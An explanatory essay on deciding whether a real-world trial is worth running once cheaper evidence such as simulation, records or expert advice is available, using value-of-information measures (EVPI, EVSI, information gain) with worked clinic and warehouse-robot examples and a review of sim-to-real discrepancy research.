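# Comparing the value of a real-world trial with cheaper sources of evidence

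## Trials, cheaper evidence and the value of information

Suppose a warehouse operator must decide whether to switch its robots to a faster way of lifting boxes. The present method is slow but acceptable, and the operator knows roughly how much stock the robots drop and how quickly their parts wear out. The faster method might save hours every day, but it might also crush boxes, wear out the robots' joints or injure someone nearby. The operator could test it with a few robots on the warehouse floor for a week. It could also run the method in a simulator (a computer model that predicts what the robots and boxes would do), read the records of another site where robots already lift this way, or ask the maintenance engineer, who has repaired the robots' joints for years.

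The week on the floor is a real-world trial: an uncertain action taken in the actual environment, at least partly to learn what it does. Simulation, recorded data and questions to people are cheaper sources, which provide evidence without anyone taking the uncertain action in the world. If the operator does not adopt the new method, its baseline action is to keep using the old one. Under the necessity test, the trial was necessary only if it would still have improved the decision after the operator had used the cheaper sources, and by enough to outweigh its cost, delay and risk.

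### Why anyone asks whether a trial was necessary

The question is pressing when a machine learns by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program improves its policy (the rule that determines its action in each situation) by acting and observing what reward follows. Some of those actions will be bad, because the program can't identify bad actions until it has some evidence. Bad actions hardly matter in a video game, but they can cause accidents on a road or a warehouse floor, and researchers in safe exploration look for ways to learn there without causing them. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts from the premise that a program in such settings cannot risk a catastrophic action even while it is still learning.

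Other sources of evidence can't fully replace learning in the real world, mostly because they leave gaps. *Escaping Offline Pessimism* (2026) calls training from scratch in driving or robotics prohibitively dangerous, but its proposed method still runs a policy in the real world to gather data near the edge of what the existing records or simulator cover well. Asking someone has a similar limit. In *Ask to Learn* (2026), a program with a fixed set of records can also query a collaborator, who shows what happens when he acts in a given situation. If he never takes some action there, no number of queries will reveal what that action does.

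Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, put the problem in its most general form. An operator has a simulator fitted to historical data and must decide if, when and how to collect more data from the real system. Their example is a shop that places its usual order and sells out. The retailer can't tell whether a larger order would also have sold. It could try one, but it could lose money by doing so. It therefore has to be selective about what it tries, because trying everything could ruin it and trying nothing would never show whether it is missing sales.

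Doctors faced this question long before roboticists did. *The Nuremberg Code* (1947), which came out of the prosecution of German doctors for experiments on prisoners, opens by noting that defenders of human experimentation justify it by its results, which benefit society and could not be obtained by other methods. The second of its ten points makes this a requirement. An experiment must be expected to yield fruitful results that are "unprocurable by other methods or means of study", and it must not be "random and unnecessary in nature". The third point requires researchers to build on animal experiments and knowledge of the disease before they experiment on people, and the sixth limits the acceptable risk according to the humanitarian importance of the problem. Together, these points come close to the necessity test.

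*The Nuremberg Code* also sets limits that no amount of useful knowledge can override. Its first point makes voluntary consent "absolutely essential", and its fifth forbids experiments where there is prior reason to expect death or disabling injury (with a possible exception for doctors who experiment on themselves). Where the Code does call for weighing, it provides no scale. Nor does it cover the ordinary case in which other methods can supply part of the result, such as the strain on a robot's joints but not the behaviour of a half-crushed box.

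### Putting a price on evidence

The scale came from decision analysis. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) explained how to value an experiment before anyone runs it. Ronald Howard developed the same idea in 1966 by asking how much a construction company should pay a spy to learn the lowest rival bid before submitting its own.

In one of Raiffa and Schlaifer's examples, a clinic director must decide whether to replace an old drug with a new one, and measures the results in patients cured. The numbers here are illustrative and chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The old drug, the baseline action, cures 65 patients in every 100. The new drug is either strong, curing 80 in 100, or weak, curing 40. Before seeing any new evidence, the director thinks strong and weak are equally likely, and these probabilities are his prior. The next 100 patients will all receive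 whichever drug he picks.

He compares the drugs by expected utility, the average payoff weighted by his probabilities. The old drug gives 65. The new one gives half of 80 plus half of 40, or 60. If he has to choose today, he keeps the old drug.

Now suppose that he could learn the truth first. Half the time he would find that the new drug is strong, switch, and cure 80; half the time he would find that it is weak, stay put, and cure 65. The average is 72.5, against 65 without the knowledge. The difference, 7.5 cures, is the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI. Write a for the action, θ for the unknown truth, U(a, θ) for the payoff and E for an average over what the director does not know:

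EVPI = E[ max over a of U(a, θ) ] − max over a of E[ U(a, θ) ]

The two terms involve the same steps in a different order, because with perfect information the director finds out the answer before he chooses instead of afterwards.

Any real study leaves some doubt, so it can't be worth more than the EVPI, which is 7.5 cures here. The director can turn down any study that would mean giving up more cures than that, without looking at its design. Raiffa and Schlaifer recommend calculating the EVPI first because it is much easier than calculating the value of a particular study.

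The value of a particular study is measured by its expected value of sample information, or EVSI. In the smallest possible trial, the director gives the new drug to one patient and sees whether she recovers. Out of a hundred such trials, the drug would be strong in fifty, with forty recoveries, and weak in fifty, with twenty recoveries. Forty of the sixty recoveries would involve a strong drug, so if the patient recovers, the director should put the chance that the drug is strong at two in three. This revised probability is his posterior, which he calculates from his prior using Bayes' rule. The new drug's expected cures rise to 66.7, just above the old drug's 65, and he switches. If the patient does not recover, the posterior falls to one in four, the expected cures fall to 50, and he stays with the old drug.

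He therefore gains 1.67 cures in the 60% of cases where the patient recovers and nothing in the rest, which comes to an EVSI of exactly 1 cure. With z for the result of the study:

EVSI = E over z { max over a of E[ U(a, θ) | z ] } − max over a of E[ U(a, θ) ]

The procedure works backwards from the possible results. The director finds the best action for each result, then averages the payoffs of those actions, weighting each by how likely the result looks today. Raiffa and Schlaifer call this preposterior analysis. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) can't be negative as long as the director's model is sound, because he can always ignore the result.

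The trial also lowers its one patient's chance of recovery from 65% on the old drug to 60% on the new one, an expected loss of 0.05 cures. Subtracting this from the EVSI leaves 0.95, which Raiffa and Schlaifer call the expected net gain of sampling. Statisticians still compare EVSI with cost. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) gives the rule that a trial should stop enrolling patients when the EVSI of the next group falls below the cost per patient.

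Subtracting cost from benefit works only if both are measured in the same unit. In the simplest version of the clinic example, that unit can be cures. For a drug with unpleasant side effects, Raiffa and Schlaifer have the director ask himself how much higher its cure rate would have to be before he would adopt it, and then deduct that margin from its cure rate. This is reasonable for nausea but becomes harder to defend as the harm gets worse.

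### Results that leave the choice where it was

If the old drug cured 70 patients in 100 instead of 65, the same one-patient trial would have an EVSI of zero. A recovery would still raise the chance that the new drug is strong from one half to two thirds, and its expected cures to 66.7 per 100, but that is fewer than the old drug's 70. The director would therefore keep the old drug whether or not the patient recovered.

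In general, if the same action is best after every possible result, the two terms of the EVSI are equal. The trial is then worth nothing to the decision, even if it is well designed and its result surprises everyone, and any cost or risk it carries is a loss. An operator who would keep the old lifting method whatever happened in a week-long trial on the floor has no decision-based reason to run it.

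A trial can have zero EVSI because it is too small, even when there is more to learn. In the changed example, the EVPI is still 5 cures, but no result from the trial would change the director's mind. A slightly larger trial, with two patients, could change it. If both recover, the chance of a strong drug rises to four in five and the expected cures rise to 72. The two-patient trial is therefore worth 0.8 of a cure.

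### Information gain is a different quantity

A second tradition values experiments without mentioning decisions at all. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, wanted a measure for experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". He took it from Claude Shannon's entropy, which measures how uncertain a probability distribution is:

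H = − (sum over the possibilities of p × log p)

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and an even chance between two possibilities has an entropy of 1 bit. The expected information gain of an observation is the average amount by which it lowers the entropy:

expected information gain = H(θ) − E over z [ H(θ | z) ]

The information a trial is expected to give about the unknown can also be calculated from the trial's possible results. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) writes it as the entropy of the result minus the entropy it would still have, on average, if the truth were known. A fair coin toss is as unpredictable as a two-outcome result can be, but it gives no information about a drug, because the toss would be just as unpredictable if the truth about the drug were known.

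The gain from the one-patient trial is about 0.12 bits whether the old drug cures 65 patients or 70, because the formula does not include payoffs. The EVSI, however, drops from 1 to 0 between the two cases.

The two measures can also rank a pair of observations in opposite orders. Suppose again that the old drug cures 65, and that a laboratory offers an assay that flags three in ten weak drugs and never flags a strong one. Without the assay, the director would keep the old drug. A flag, which comes up 15% of the time, shows that the new drug is weak, so he still keeps the old one. A clean result raises the chance that the new drug is strong to 59% and its expected cures to 63.5, which is still below 65, so his choice doesn't change. The assay therefore has an EVSI of zero, even though it provides about 0.17 bits, more than observing the patient does. Ranking by information gain would favour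 the assay, but anyone who had to pick a drug straight afterwards should prefer to observe the patient.

People use information gain because they often can't state the payoffs. Bernardo, in *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979), observed that a scientist designing an experiment typically has no clear idea of what utility to maximise. Manathunga, Osgood and colleagues (2026), in *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance*, report the same problem in public health, where nobody knows in advance all the ways a better estimate of infections will improve people's health.

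Bernardo also showed a close connection between the two traditions. If the decision is which probability distribution to report, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability the report gave to whatever turned out to be true, then the value of an experiment to the reporter is exactly its expected information gain. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) starts from this result. Under mild conditions, the logarithm is the only reward that both makes honest reporting the best policy and depends only on the probability given to the truth.

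The choice between the two measures therefore depends mostly on whether the experimenter knows how the data will be used. Information gain suits an experimenter who wants an accurate picture but doesn't yet know its uses. The warehouse operator will use the data to choose between two ways of lifting, and the retailer also knows its use for the data. Parikh and colleagues accordingly follow Howard in valuing data by its effect on results in the real system, not by information gain.

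The assay's value of zero assumes that the director decides as soon as the assay is done. Suppose instead that he can still try the drug on a patient afterwards, and that the two results are independent given the drug's true strength. If the assay raises a flag, the trial is worth nothing. If the assay comes back clean, he is closer to switching than he was, and the trial's value rises from 1 cure to 2.9. A trial's EVSI computed after the cheaper evidence is in is called its residual value, and it can be lower or higher than the trial's original value.

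## The necessity test as a calculation

Suppose the warehouse operator has run the simulator, read the other site's records and talked to the engineer. Write D for everything it learned from them, Y for the result that a week on the floor would give, and θ, as before, for the unknown truth about the new lifting method. The residual value of the trial is

residual value = E over Y { max over a of E[ U(a, θ) | Y, D ] } − max over a of E[ U(a, θ) | D ]

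This is the EVSI formula from the clinic, except that the operator starts from what the cheaper sources have told it.

*The Value of Information in Retrospect* (Parsons and Bao, 2018) derives the same quantity starting from a single case. It compares the action that looks best given D with the action that looks best given D and Y. Once the truth is known, Y's contribution is the payoff of the second action minus the payoff of the first. The operator can't calculate this difference beforehand, because it depends on the truth and on a result that doesn't exist yet, so the operator averages over both.

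The trial passes the necessity test if

residual value > cost + expected harm + cost of delay

and if no remaining cheaper source should come first. Expected harm is the size of each possible accident multiplied by its probability, and the cost of delay is what the operator loses while it waits for the result. Multiplying works for crushed boxes, but it works badly for a harm that would leave the operator unable to use what it had learned.

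Both sides of the inequality need the same scale and unit. In health research, Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) multiply the benefit per person by the number of people, present and future, the decision will affect (*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*). The operator should likewise count the total gain over all the robots and years its choice will cover, because almost any trial would look too expensive compared with a single day's savings.

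### Why the trial's standalone value is the wrong number

Leaving out D gives the value of the trial by itself, which includes everything the trial would reveal, even what the simulator could have revealed with some computing time. *Selling supplemental information* (2025) deals with the same problem in a market for data, where the buyer already owns one source. To her, a second source is worth only the difference between deciding with both and deciding with the one she has.

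The usual definition of EVSI can give either the residual or the standalone value of a trial. Jackson and colleagues start from beliefs "under all current information", so their EVSI is the residual value if the simulator has already run and the standalone value if it hasn't. The result doesn't show which of the two an analyst has calculated.

A source's standalone value can also be lower than its residual value, as it was for the clinic's trial after a clean assay. Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2010), in *When Are Signals Complements or Substitutes?*, call two sources substitutes if, in every decision, each becomes less valuable once the other is available, and complements if each becomes more valuable. Two advisors who always say the same thing are substitutes. An enemy's coded messages and the key to the code are complements, since neither is any use alone. The warehouse might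 also have complements, if a floor test produced a strain reading that meant nothing until the engineer explained how much strain ruins a joint. Many pairs are neither, because one source makes the other more valuable in some decisions and less valuable in others. No standard discount can therefore convert a standalone value into a residual one.

### The warehouse in numbers

The following figures are illustrative and in thousands of dollars. The operator's beliefs about the new method's total gain over the baseline follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 100, so it thinks the method is as likely to lose money as to make it, and a gain or loss of 100 wouldn't surprise it.

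The variance, which is the standard deviation squared, is 10,000. It splits into four independent parts. Simulation can reveal a part with variance 6,400, the records can reveal one with variance 1,100, and the engineer can reveal one with variance 900. The remaining 1,600 comes from things that happen only on the floor, such as the behaviour of a half-crushed box. The trial reveals all four parts and costs 6, including expected harm and delay.

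To value a source, the operator needs to know how much it is likely to change the estimate. *Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models* (2013) gives the rule for normal distributions. Before the evidence arrives, the future estimate has the same mean as the current one and a variance equal to the variance the evidence will remove. The cheaper sources together remove a variance of 8,400, so the change they make to the estimate has a standard deviation of 91.7. If the operator starts out exactly undecided, evidence is worth about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the change it makes. The cheaper sources together are therefore worth 36.6, and the trial alone is worth 39.9.

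On its own, the trial is worth 39.9, more than six times its cost of 6. But the cheaper sources would give the operator 36.6 of that value. The trial therefore adds 3.3 on average, which is less than it costs, so it fails the test in advance. An operator that used the cheaper sources and then ran the trial regardless of what they showed would expect to lose 2.7 by running it.

That subtraction works only because 36.6 is the value of the three cheaper sources taken together. The sum of the values of separate pieces of evidence can differ from their combined value. Alone, the four parts would be worth 31.9, 13.2, 12.0 and 16.0, a total of about 73, but knowing everything is worth only 39.9.

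The sum of the separate values can also be too low. *Additivity of Information Value in Two-Act Linear Loss Decisions with Normal Priors* (Keisler, 2005) derives the conditions under which this happens. Suppose the operator had expected the new method to lose 100. Learning the simulated part alone would then be worth 4.0, and learning the other three parts would be worth 1.2, but learning all four would be worth 8.3. The expected loss would be so large that a single piece of good news would often not be enough to change the choice.

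### What changes once the cheaper sources have reported

The figure of 3.3 is an average over all the results the cheaper sources might produce. Once those results are in, the operator has a specific estimate of the gain, m, and only the part that shows up on the floor is still unknown. That part has a standard deviation of 40, the square root of 1,600. The trial's value now depends on how close m is to zero.

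| Estimated gain (m) | Residual value | Residual value minus cost | Chance that the trial reverses the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 | +10.0 | 50% |
| 20 or −20 | 7.9 | +1.9 | 31% |
| 27 or −27 | 6.0 | about 0 | 25% |
| 60 or −60 | 1.2 | −4.8 | 7% |

The trial breaks even when m is about +27 or −27. Initially, there is about a 23% chance that m will fall between these values, in which case the trial passes the necessity test. The operator can't tell whether the trial will pass until it has used the cheaper sources, but it can rule out a much more expensive trial at the start. The residual value never rises above 16.0, so a trial costing 20 would fail whatever evidence came from the simulator, the records and the engineer.

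The sign of m does not affect the trial's value. A trial that might stop the operator from adopting a new method is worth just as much as one that might lead the operator to adopt it, though people tend to think of a trial as a way to prove that a new method works.

The operator also needs to check that the cheaper sources are worth their cost. If it uses all three and then runs the trial only when m is within 27 of zero, its expected gain is 37.6, after paying for any trial but before paying for the sources. If it runs the trial without them, its expected gain is 33.9 after paying for the trial. Using all three sources first is therefore better only if they cost less than 3.7 altogether. If building the simulator alone cost 5, the operator would do better to start with the trial than to pay for all three sources first.

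The second condition of the test applies when a cheap source is still unused. Suppose m is exactly 0 after the operator has used the simulator and the records, and nobody has asked the engineer. The trial would be worth 19.9, over three times its cost, so it meets the first condition. But there is a 37% chance that the engineer's answer would move m more than 27 from zero, and the trial would then no longer be worth running. If asking the engineer costs almost nothing, the operator should do that first.

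### The formula behind the figures

All of these values come from the normal loss formula, which dates from the early work of Schlaifer and Raiffa. Measure everything as a gain over the baseline, so that keeping the old method pays 0. Let m be the present estimate for the new method, and let s be the standard deviation of the amount by which the evidence will move it. After seeing the evidence, the operator adopts the new method only if the revised estimate is above zero. On average it therefore gets

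E[ max(revised estimate, 0) ] = m × Φ(m/s) + s × φ(m/s)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023), in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*, give an equivalent expression. Without the evidence, the operator gets m or 0, whichever is larger. Subtracting that leaves

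value of the evidence = s × [ φ(c) − c × (1 − Φ(c)) ], where c = |m| / s

The quantity c is the distance between the present estimate and a tie, measured in standard deviations. At a tie, c is 0 and the bracket equals 0.399, the source of the earlier "about 0.4". When m is 60 and s is 40, c is 1.5, the bracket falls to 0.029, and the trial is worth 1.2.

The same formula applies to evidence that leaves some doubt. *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel, 2008) shows that s equals ρσ, where ρ is the correlation between the evidence and the true gain, and σ is the standard deviation of that gain. At an exact tie, imperfect evidence is therefore worth ρ times as much as perfect information. The operator's cheaper sources remove 84% of the variance, so ρ is √0.84, or about 0.92, and they capture 92% of the value.

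The rule of thumb fails when the options are not tied. In Bickel's example, an oil company expects a well to earn $10 million, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and can buy a seismic survey for $2 million. If the company is indifferent to risk, perfect information about the well would be worth $3.96 million, but the formula values the survey, which has a correlation of 0.5, at only $0.83 million. Taking half the value of perfect information would give $1.98 million, almost exactly the survey's price. With the risk aversion that Bickel assumes for this company, the survey's value rises to about $1.26 million, which is still below its price, so the company should turn it down.

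Medical researchers sometimes use the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) to test whether a trial is necessary. *Using value of information methods to determine the optimal sample size*, which concerns trials of alcohol treatment for HIV patients in East Africa, describes the EVPI as a way to determine "the necessity of conducting a new trial" and treats a positive EVPI as a necessary condition. That condition is correct but very easy to meet, because the EVPI is positive whenever there is any chance that the truth would change the choice. When m is 60, the operator's remaining EVPI is 1.2, and the trial fails the necessity test by a wide margin.

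The EVPI is better at ruling trials out, as it was in the clinic. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* proposes that researchers repeat that check at each interim analysis, using the data so far, to see whether they can stop the trial early.

The formula assumes two options and a normal distribution (a bell curve). Lee and colleagues extended it to three options and tried it on a trial of inhalers for chronic lung disease. It gave an EVPI of $1,019, close to the $976 they got by repeatedly resampling the patients' data. They warn that the results can mislead when the distribution isn't normal, as it wouldn't be for a lifting method that usually saves a little money but very occasionally injures someone.

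### When a cheaper source makes the trial redundant

So far we have applied the test to one operator with one set of payoffs, but a cheaper source can sometimes make a trial pointless for everyone. In 1951, the mathematician David Blackwell identified the condition under which one source of evidence is at least as good as another for every possible decision. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) restates his theorem, which says this holds exactly when the second source could be produced by adding noise to the first. For example, a blurred copy of a photograph is never more useful than the original for any purpose.

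To apply this to a trial, the operator has to compare the cheaper sources alone with the cheaper sources plus the trial. Comparing a cheaper source with the trial by itself gives the wrong answer. Suppose, in a variation on the example, that a simulator estimates the gain with an error that has a standard deviation of 50, a one-day floor test estimates it with an error that has a standard deviation of 100, and the two errors are unrelated. Anyone who could have only one should take the simulator, whatever the decision. But if the simulator left the operator exactly undecided, the floor test would still be worth 7.3, because it would add new information despite being less accurate.

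The trial is redundant for every decision only if the operator could simulate its result by taking D and adding noise unrelated to the truth. For example, suppose the engineer's logbook contains the exact rate at which the new lift wears out these robots' joints. A floor test that measured only wear, with a less accurate gauge, would be worth nothing to anyone who had the logbook.

Such cases are rare because a cheaper source usually leaves out part of the real system. In the warehouse example, that part has a variance of 1,600. The trial fails the necessity test for this operator when m is 60, but an operator with more money at stake might pay to learn about the part left out.

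Even when two sources compete directly, Blackwell's ordering usually can't rank them. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes, illustrates this with an exercise that can be adapted to the warehouse. Suppose the new method either wears out the robots' joints, crushes boxes or does neither, and that all three are equally likely. The simulator can detect only wear, and a short floor test can detect only crushing. For an operator that stores steel parts, crushing doesn't matter, so the simulator settles the decision and the floor test is worthless. The reverse is true for an operator that stores eggs and rents its robots, because crushing matters and the robots' owner bears the wear.

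The ranking is even harder to establish if it must hold regardless of what other evidence people already have. Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024) found in *Comparisons of Signals* that one source is then better than another only if each of its possible results either reveals the truth completely or includes everything the other source would have reported. To beat a floor trial by that standard, every simulator result would have to either settle the question or predict exactly what the trial would show.

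### Judging the trial beforehand and by its outcome

The residual value is an average over all the possible results of the trial, but afterwards it's easy to judge the trial by the one result it produced. When m is 20, the trial passes the test, but 69% of the time it will only confirm the choice the operator was going to make anyway, and the week on the floor will look like a waste.

When m is 60, the trial fails the necessity test, so an operator that follows the test adopts the new method without a trial. In 7% of such cases, the method will lose money. A trial would then have prevented an average loss of 17.5, almost three times its cost, and the operator will look careless for having skipped it. The operator still made the right decision, because whether the trial was necessary depends on what the operator could have known when it chose.

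Experiments suggest that people find this distinction hard to keep. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, some participants judged in advance whether a city should take precautions against a flood that might damage riverside property, while others judged the question as a lawsuit after the flood had happened. According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, 24% of the first group wanted the city to pay for the precaution, compared with 56.9% of the second. The second group also gave higher estimates of the flood's likelihood.

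People may misjudge the probability, and they may also judge a decision by how it turned out. In the five studies reported in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, students rated other people's medical decisions and gambles more favourably when they had turned out well, even though the students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had had. The first study had only 20 participants, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 and found the same bias.

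An outcome can still be evidence about the decision. *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article, argues that it may indicate how probable the outcome was beforehand, or how carefully someone decided. If the operator estimated the chance of an injury at one in ten thousand and the trial injures someone in its first hour, a reviewer has good reason to ask how the operator reached that estimate. The operator's defence would then depend on the evidence it had for the estimate at the time.

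Parsons and Bao offer a more systematic way to learn from results. They calculate the value of a piece of data before and after seeing it, then divide the second figure by the first. If the model is sound, this ratio averages 1. They tried it on a well-known set of American employment figures for 1947 to 1962. The observation for 1951 had the most influence on the estimates, over two and a half times as much as the rest of the data would have suggested. The one for 1962 had the second most, but about as much as expected.

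For the warehouse operator, a trial at m = 20 has a ratio of 0 when it confirms the choice and about 3.2, on average, when it reverses the choice. The operator can learn very little from one result. But if the ratios from dozens of trials averaged well below 1, it would have reason to think it had been overestimating what trials add. To check this, it has to write down m and the residual value before each trial starts.

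## What a simulator cannot tell

The warehouse figures rest on the assumption that simulation could resolve at most 6,400 of the 10,000 units of variance in the operator's estimate. More simulated lifts would make that part more precise but wouldn't raise the limit. The limit comes from the discrepancy, the difference between what a simulator predicts and what the real system does. More simulation can't reveal the discrepancy, but the operator can estimate its likely size.

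### Simulator output plus discrepancy

The standard model comes from the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan. In 2000 they used it to link a slow, accurate computer program with a fast, rough one, and a year later they extended it to simulators and real measurements. Write x for the settings of an action, such as lifting speed and grip force, S(x) for the simulator's output at those settings and R(x) for the real response. Then

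R(x) = b × S(x) + δ(x)

The scale factor b corrects a simulator whose outputs are consistently too large or too small. The model treats the discrepancy δ as unrelated to S. Real measurements also contain random noise. Repeating the same lift averages out the noise but not the discrepancy. The discrepancy usually changes smoothly with the settings, so a real lift at one speed is also evidence about nearby speeds.

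Because S and δ are unrelated, their variances add up:

Var(R) = b² × Var(S) + Var(δ)

Enough simulation removes the whole of the first term and none of the second. If ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results, the first term is a fraction ρ² of the total, which leaves

Var(δ) / Var(R) = 1 − ρ²

A correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variance however long the simulator runs. In the warehouse example, that left 3,600 units for the records, the engineer and the floor to reduce. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19%, and leaving only 1% requires a correlation of about 0.995.

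As simulation increases, the value of a trial falls even more slowly than the variance, because when the options are tied, that value depends on the standard deviation. For an undecided operator with no other cheaper source of evidence, a trial that revealed everything would be worth $39,900 before any simulation and $23,900 after unlimited simulation.

### Precise answers that are wrong

Suppose the simulator is the operator's only cheaper source, and after thousands of runs its estimate of the new method's gain is 50, with a standard error of 1. The discrepancy between the simulator and the real warehouse has a standard deviation of 60. Once the operator includes it, the chance of a loss is 20% and the trial is worth 6.8, which is more than its cost of 6. An operator that ignores the discrepancy will conclude that the new method can't lose money and that a trial is worth nothing. More runs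 don't correct this mistake, because they only shrink the standard error around the same estimate.

Fitting the simulator to real data doesn't necessarily help either. In 2014, Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showed this with a simple machine whose simulator left out friction. When they fitted the simulator to measurements from the machine and ignored the discrepancy, their estimate of the machine's efficiency was confident but wrong. Adding a discrepancy term corrected the predictions within the range of the measurements, but to recover the true efficiency they also needed realistic assumptions about the discrepancy. The warehouse operator could make the same mistake by fitting its simulator to data from light boxes. If the fitted motor strength were too low, it could compensate for the missing friction. The fit might then look perfect, but the predictions for heavy boxes could still be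 badly wrong.

### One second of simulation or thirty of experiment

*Virtual vs. Real* (Marco, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2017) is an early demonstration of how to use a discrepancy model to choose between simulation and experiment. The researchers wanted to tune the two settings of a controller for a motorised cart that balances a pole upright. They scored each pair of settings by an error that rose when the cart or pole strayed from balance or the motor worked harder.

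They modelled the error with a Gaussian process, which predicts the result at untried settings from the results at tried ones and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. It needs a kernel, a formula for how closely any two results should be related. Theirs was

k = k_sim(x, x′) + r × r′ × k_err(x, x′)

where x and x′ are the settings of the two runs, and r and r′ are each 1 for a real experiment and 0 for a simulation. Two real experiments share both terms. If either run is a simulation, the product is zero and only k_sim connects them. Simulation can therefore reduce only the uncertainty in k_sim, and the uncertainty in k_err remains until someone runs the real cart. This is Kennedy and O'Hagan's model with the scale factor fixed at 1.

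At each step the algorithm calculates how much each available simulation or experiment would be expected to reduce the entropy of the distribution over which settings are best. It divides that by the effort, which was 1 second for a simulation and 30 seconds for an experiment. Without that division it would always choose an experiment on the real cart. Like any information gain, this measure ignores payoffs, but the information is at least about the choice the engineer has to make.

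In one run, the algorithm began with nine simulations, which identified regions where the controller would be unstable. It switched to a real experiment at step 10, went back to simulation, and stopped after a second real experiment at step 14. A fixed plan of simulating first and experimenting afterwards would not have allowed more simulations after the first experiment.

Marco and colleagues ran this method ten times and compared it with ten runs of a method that used only the real cart:

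| | Simulation and experiment | Experiment only |
|---|---|---|
| Average physical experiments | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Average simulations | 11.9 | 0 |
| Runs with no stabilising controller | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The saving in effort was small, at about 93 seconds compared with 105, counting 30 seconds per experiment and 1 per simulation. The larger gain was in the controllers, which were 33% better on average, though part of that figure comes from the fixed penalty given to each failed run. With only ten runs, a gap as large as four failures to none would turn up about 9% of the time even if the two methods were equally reliable.

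The researchers chose the kernel's settings from initial experiments, so the method needed some real data before it started. Under these settings, the simulator accounted for only 4% of the initial variance in the real error, equivalent to a correlation of 0.2. It was still useful, presumably because a simulation took little effort and could expose a hopeless controller without a real trial.

Multi-fidelity optimisation, which combines a cheap source with real experiments, can cost more than real experiments alone when the cheap source predicts real results poorly. It spends effort on that source and then more effort correcting the errors it caused. In 2023, Petrus Mikkola and colleagues introduced a safeguard that, with high probability, keeps the result close to what real experiments alone would have achieved.

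The discrepancy may also vary between situations, in which case distrusting the whole simulator discards its accurate results. Niu, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *When to Trust Your Simulator*, trained a program on real records and simulated experience together. They used two classifiers to estimate how much more likely each simulated outcome was in the simulator than in reality. Where the mismatch was large, their method lowered the value it assigned to the simulated action. But the classifiers learn the difference from the real records, so their estimates are least reliable for actions that those records barely include.

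### How well simulated scores predict real ones

Robotics researchers have recently published many comparisons between simulated and real performance, and most of the headline figures are high. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between its simulated scores and the results of 752 real picking tasks. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports 0.91 over three tasks, and *DREAM* (2026) reports 0.98 and 0.99 on its two tasks. In *DREAM*, three types of policy also ranked in the same order in simulation and on the robot.

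Some of these checks are easier to pass than they look. A random ordering of three policies would match the real one a sixth of the time. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) tested the agreement between simulated and real results on only one task, putting a carrot on a plate, because rebuilding its simulated scenes in a real room is so difficult. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) used a learned model as its simulator and drew every starting position from the range on which that model was trained. The strong correlations it reports are therefore weak evidence of how well the simulator would predict real results in unfamiliar situations.

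A harder test is to run the same policies in several simulators. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators on five robot policies that follow written instructions. The average rank correlation with real performance, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, was 0.40 for the worst simulator and 0.70 for the best. Even within one simulator, the correlation was 1 when the researchers reworded the instructions and 0 when they changed the lighting and other visual conditions. Under those visual changes, the simulator ranked the policy that performed best in reality fourth out of five.

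Training the policies briefly on data from the best simulator raised that simulator's average from 0.70 to 0.875, but too much of this training could overfit them to its scenes and hide how badly they would perform elsewhere. The real rankings are also uncertain, because they come from only five real runs for each policy, task and condition.

A simulator can rank methods correctly and still get their scores wrong. In *DREAM*, simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below real success. *GSWorld* (2025) compared two policies on four tasks, and the simulated score was lower than the real one in all eight cases, by 6 to 20 points. An operator that compared the new lifting method's simulated score with the old method's real record could therefore reject a better method. Simulating both methods helps if the simulator underrates them equally, but the errors may differ. On the sauce-pouring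 task in *GSWorld*, one policy beat the other by 20 points in reality and by 12 in simulation.

### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

If a simulator's scores are consistently off, a few real runs can measure the error. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, which Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied to robot arms. Their estimate has two parts:

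estimate = average simulated score over many scenes + average of (real score − simulated score) over the scenes run both ways

Suppose a robot succeeds in 60% of 5,000 simulated scenes, and in 60 scenes run both in simulation and in reality, its real success rate is 8 points higher than its simulated one. The resulting estimate of 68% is unbiased even if the simulator is poor, as long as the scenes are a fair sample of what the robot will meet. More simulation makes the 60% more precise, but the 8 points still depend on 60 real runs, so extra simulation eventually stops helping. In one of Badithela and colleagues' tests, this happened within 5,000 additional simulations.

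Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, used a closely related technique called control variates, which multiplies the simulated scores by a coefficient before using them, much as b does in Kennedy and O'Hagan's model. They proved that with n scenes run both ways and k run only in simulation, the best coefficient gives an estimate with variance

(1/n) × [1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)] × Var(R)

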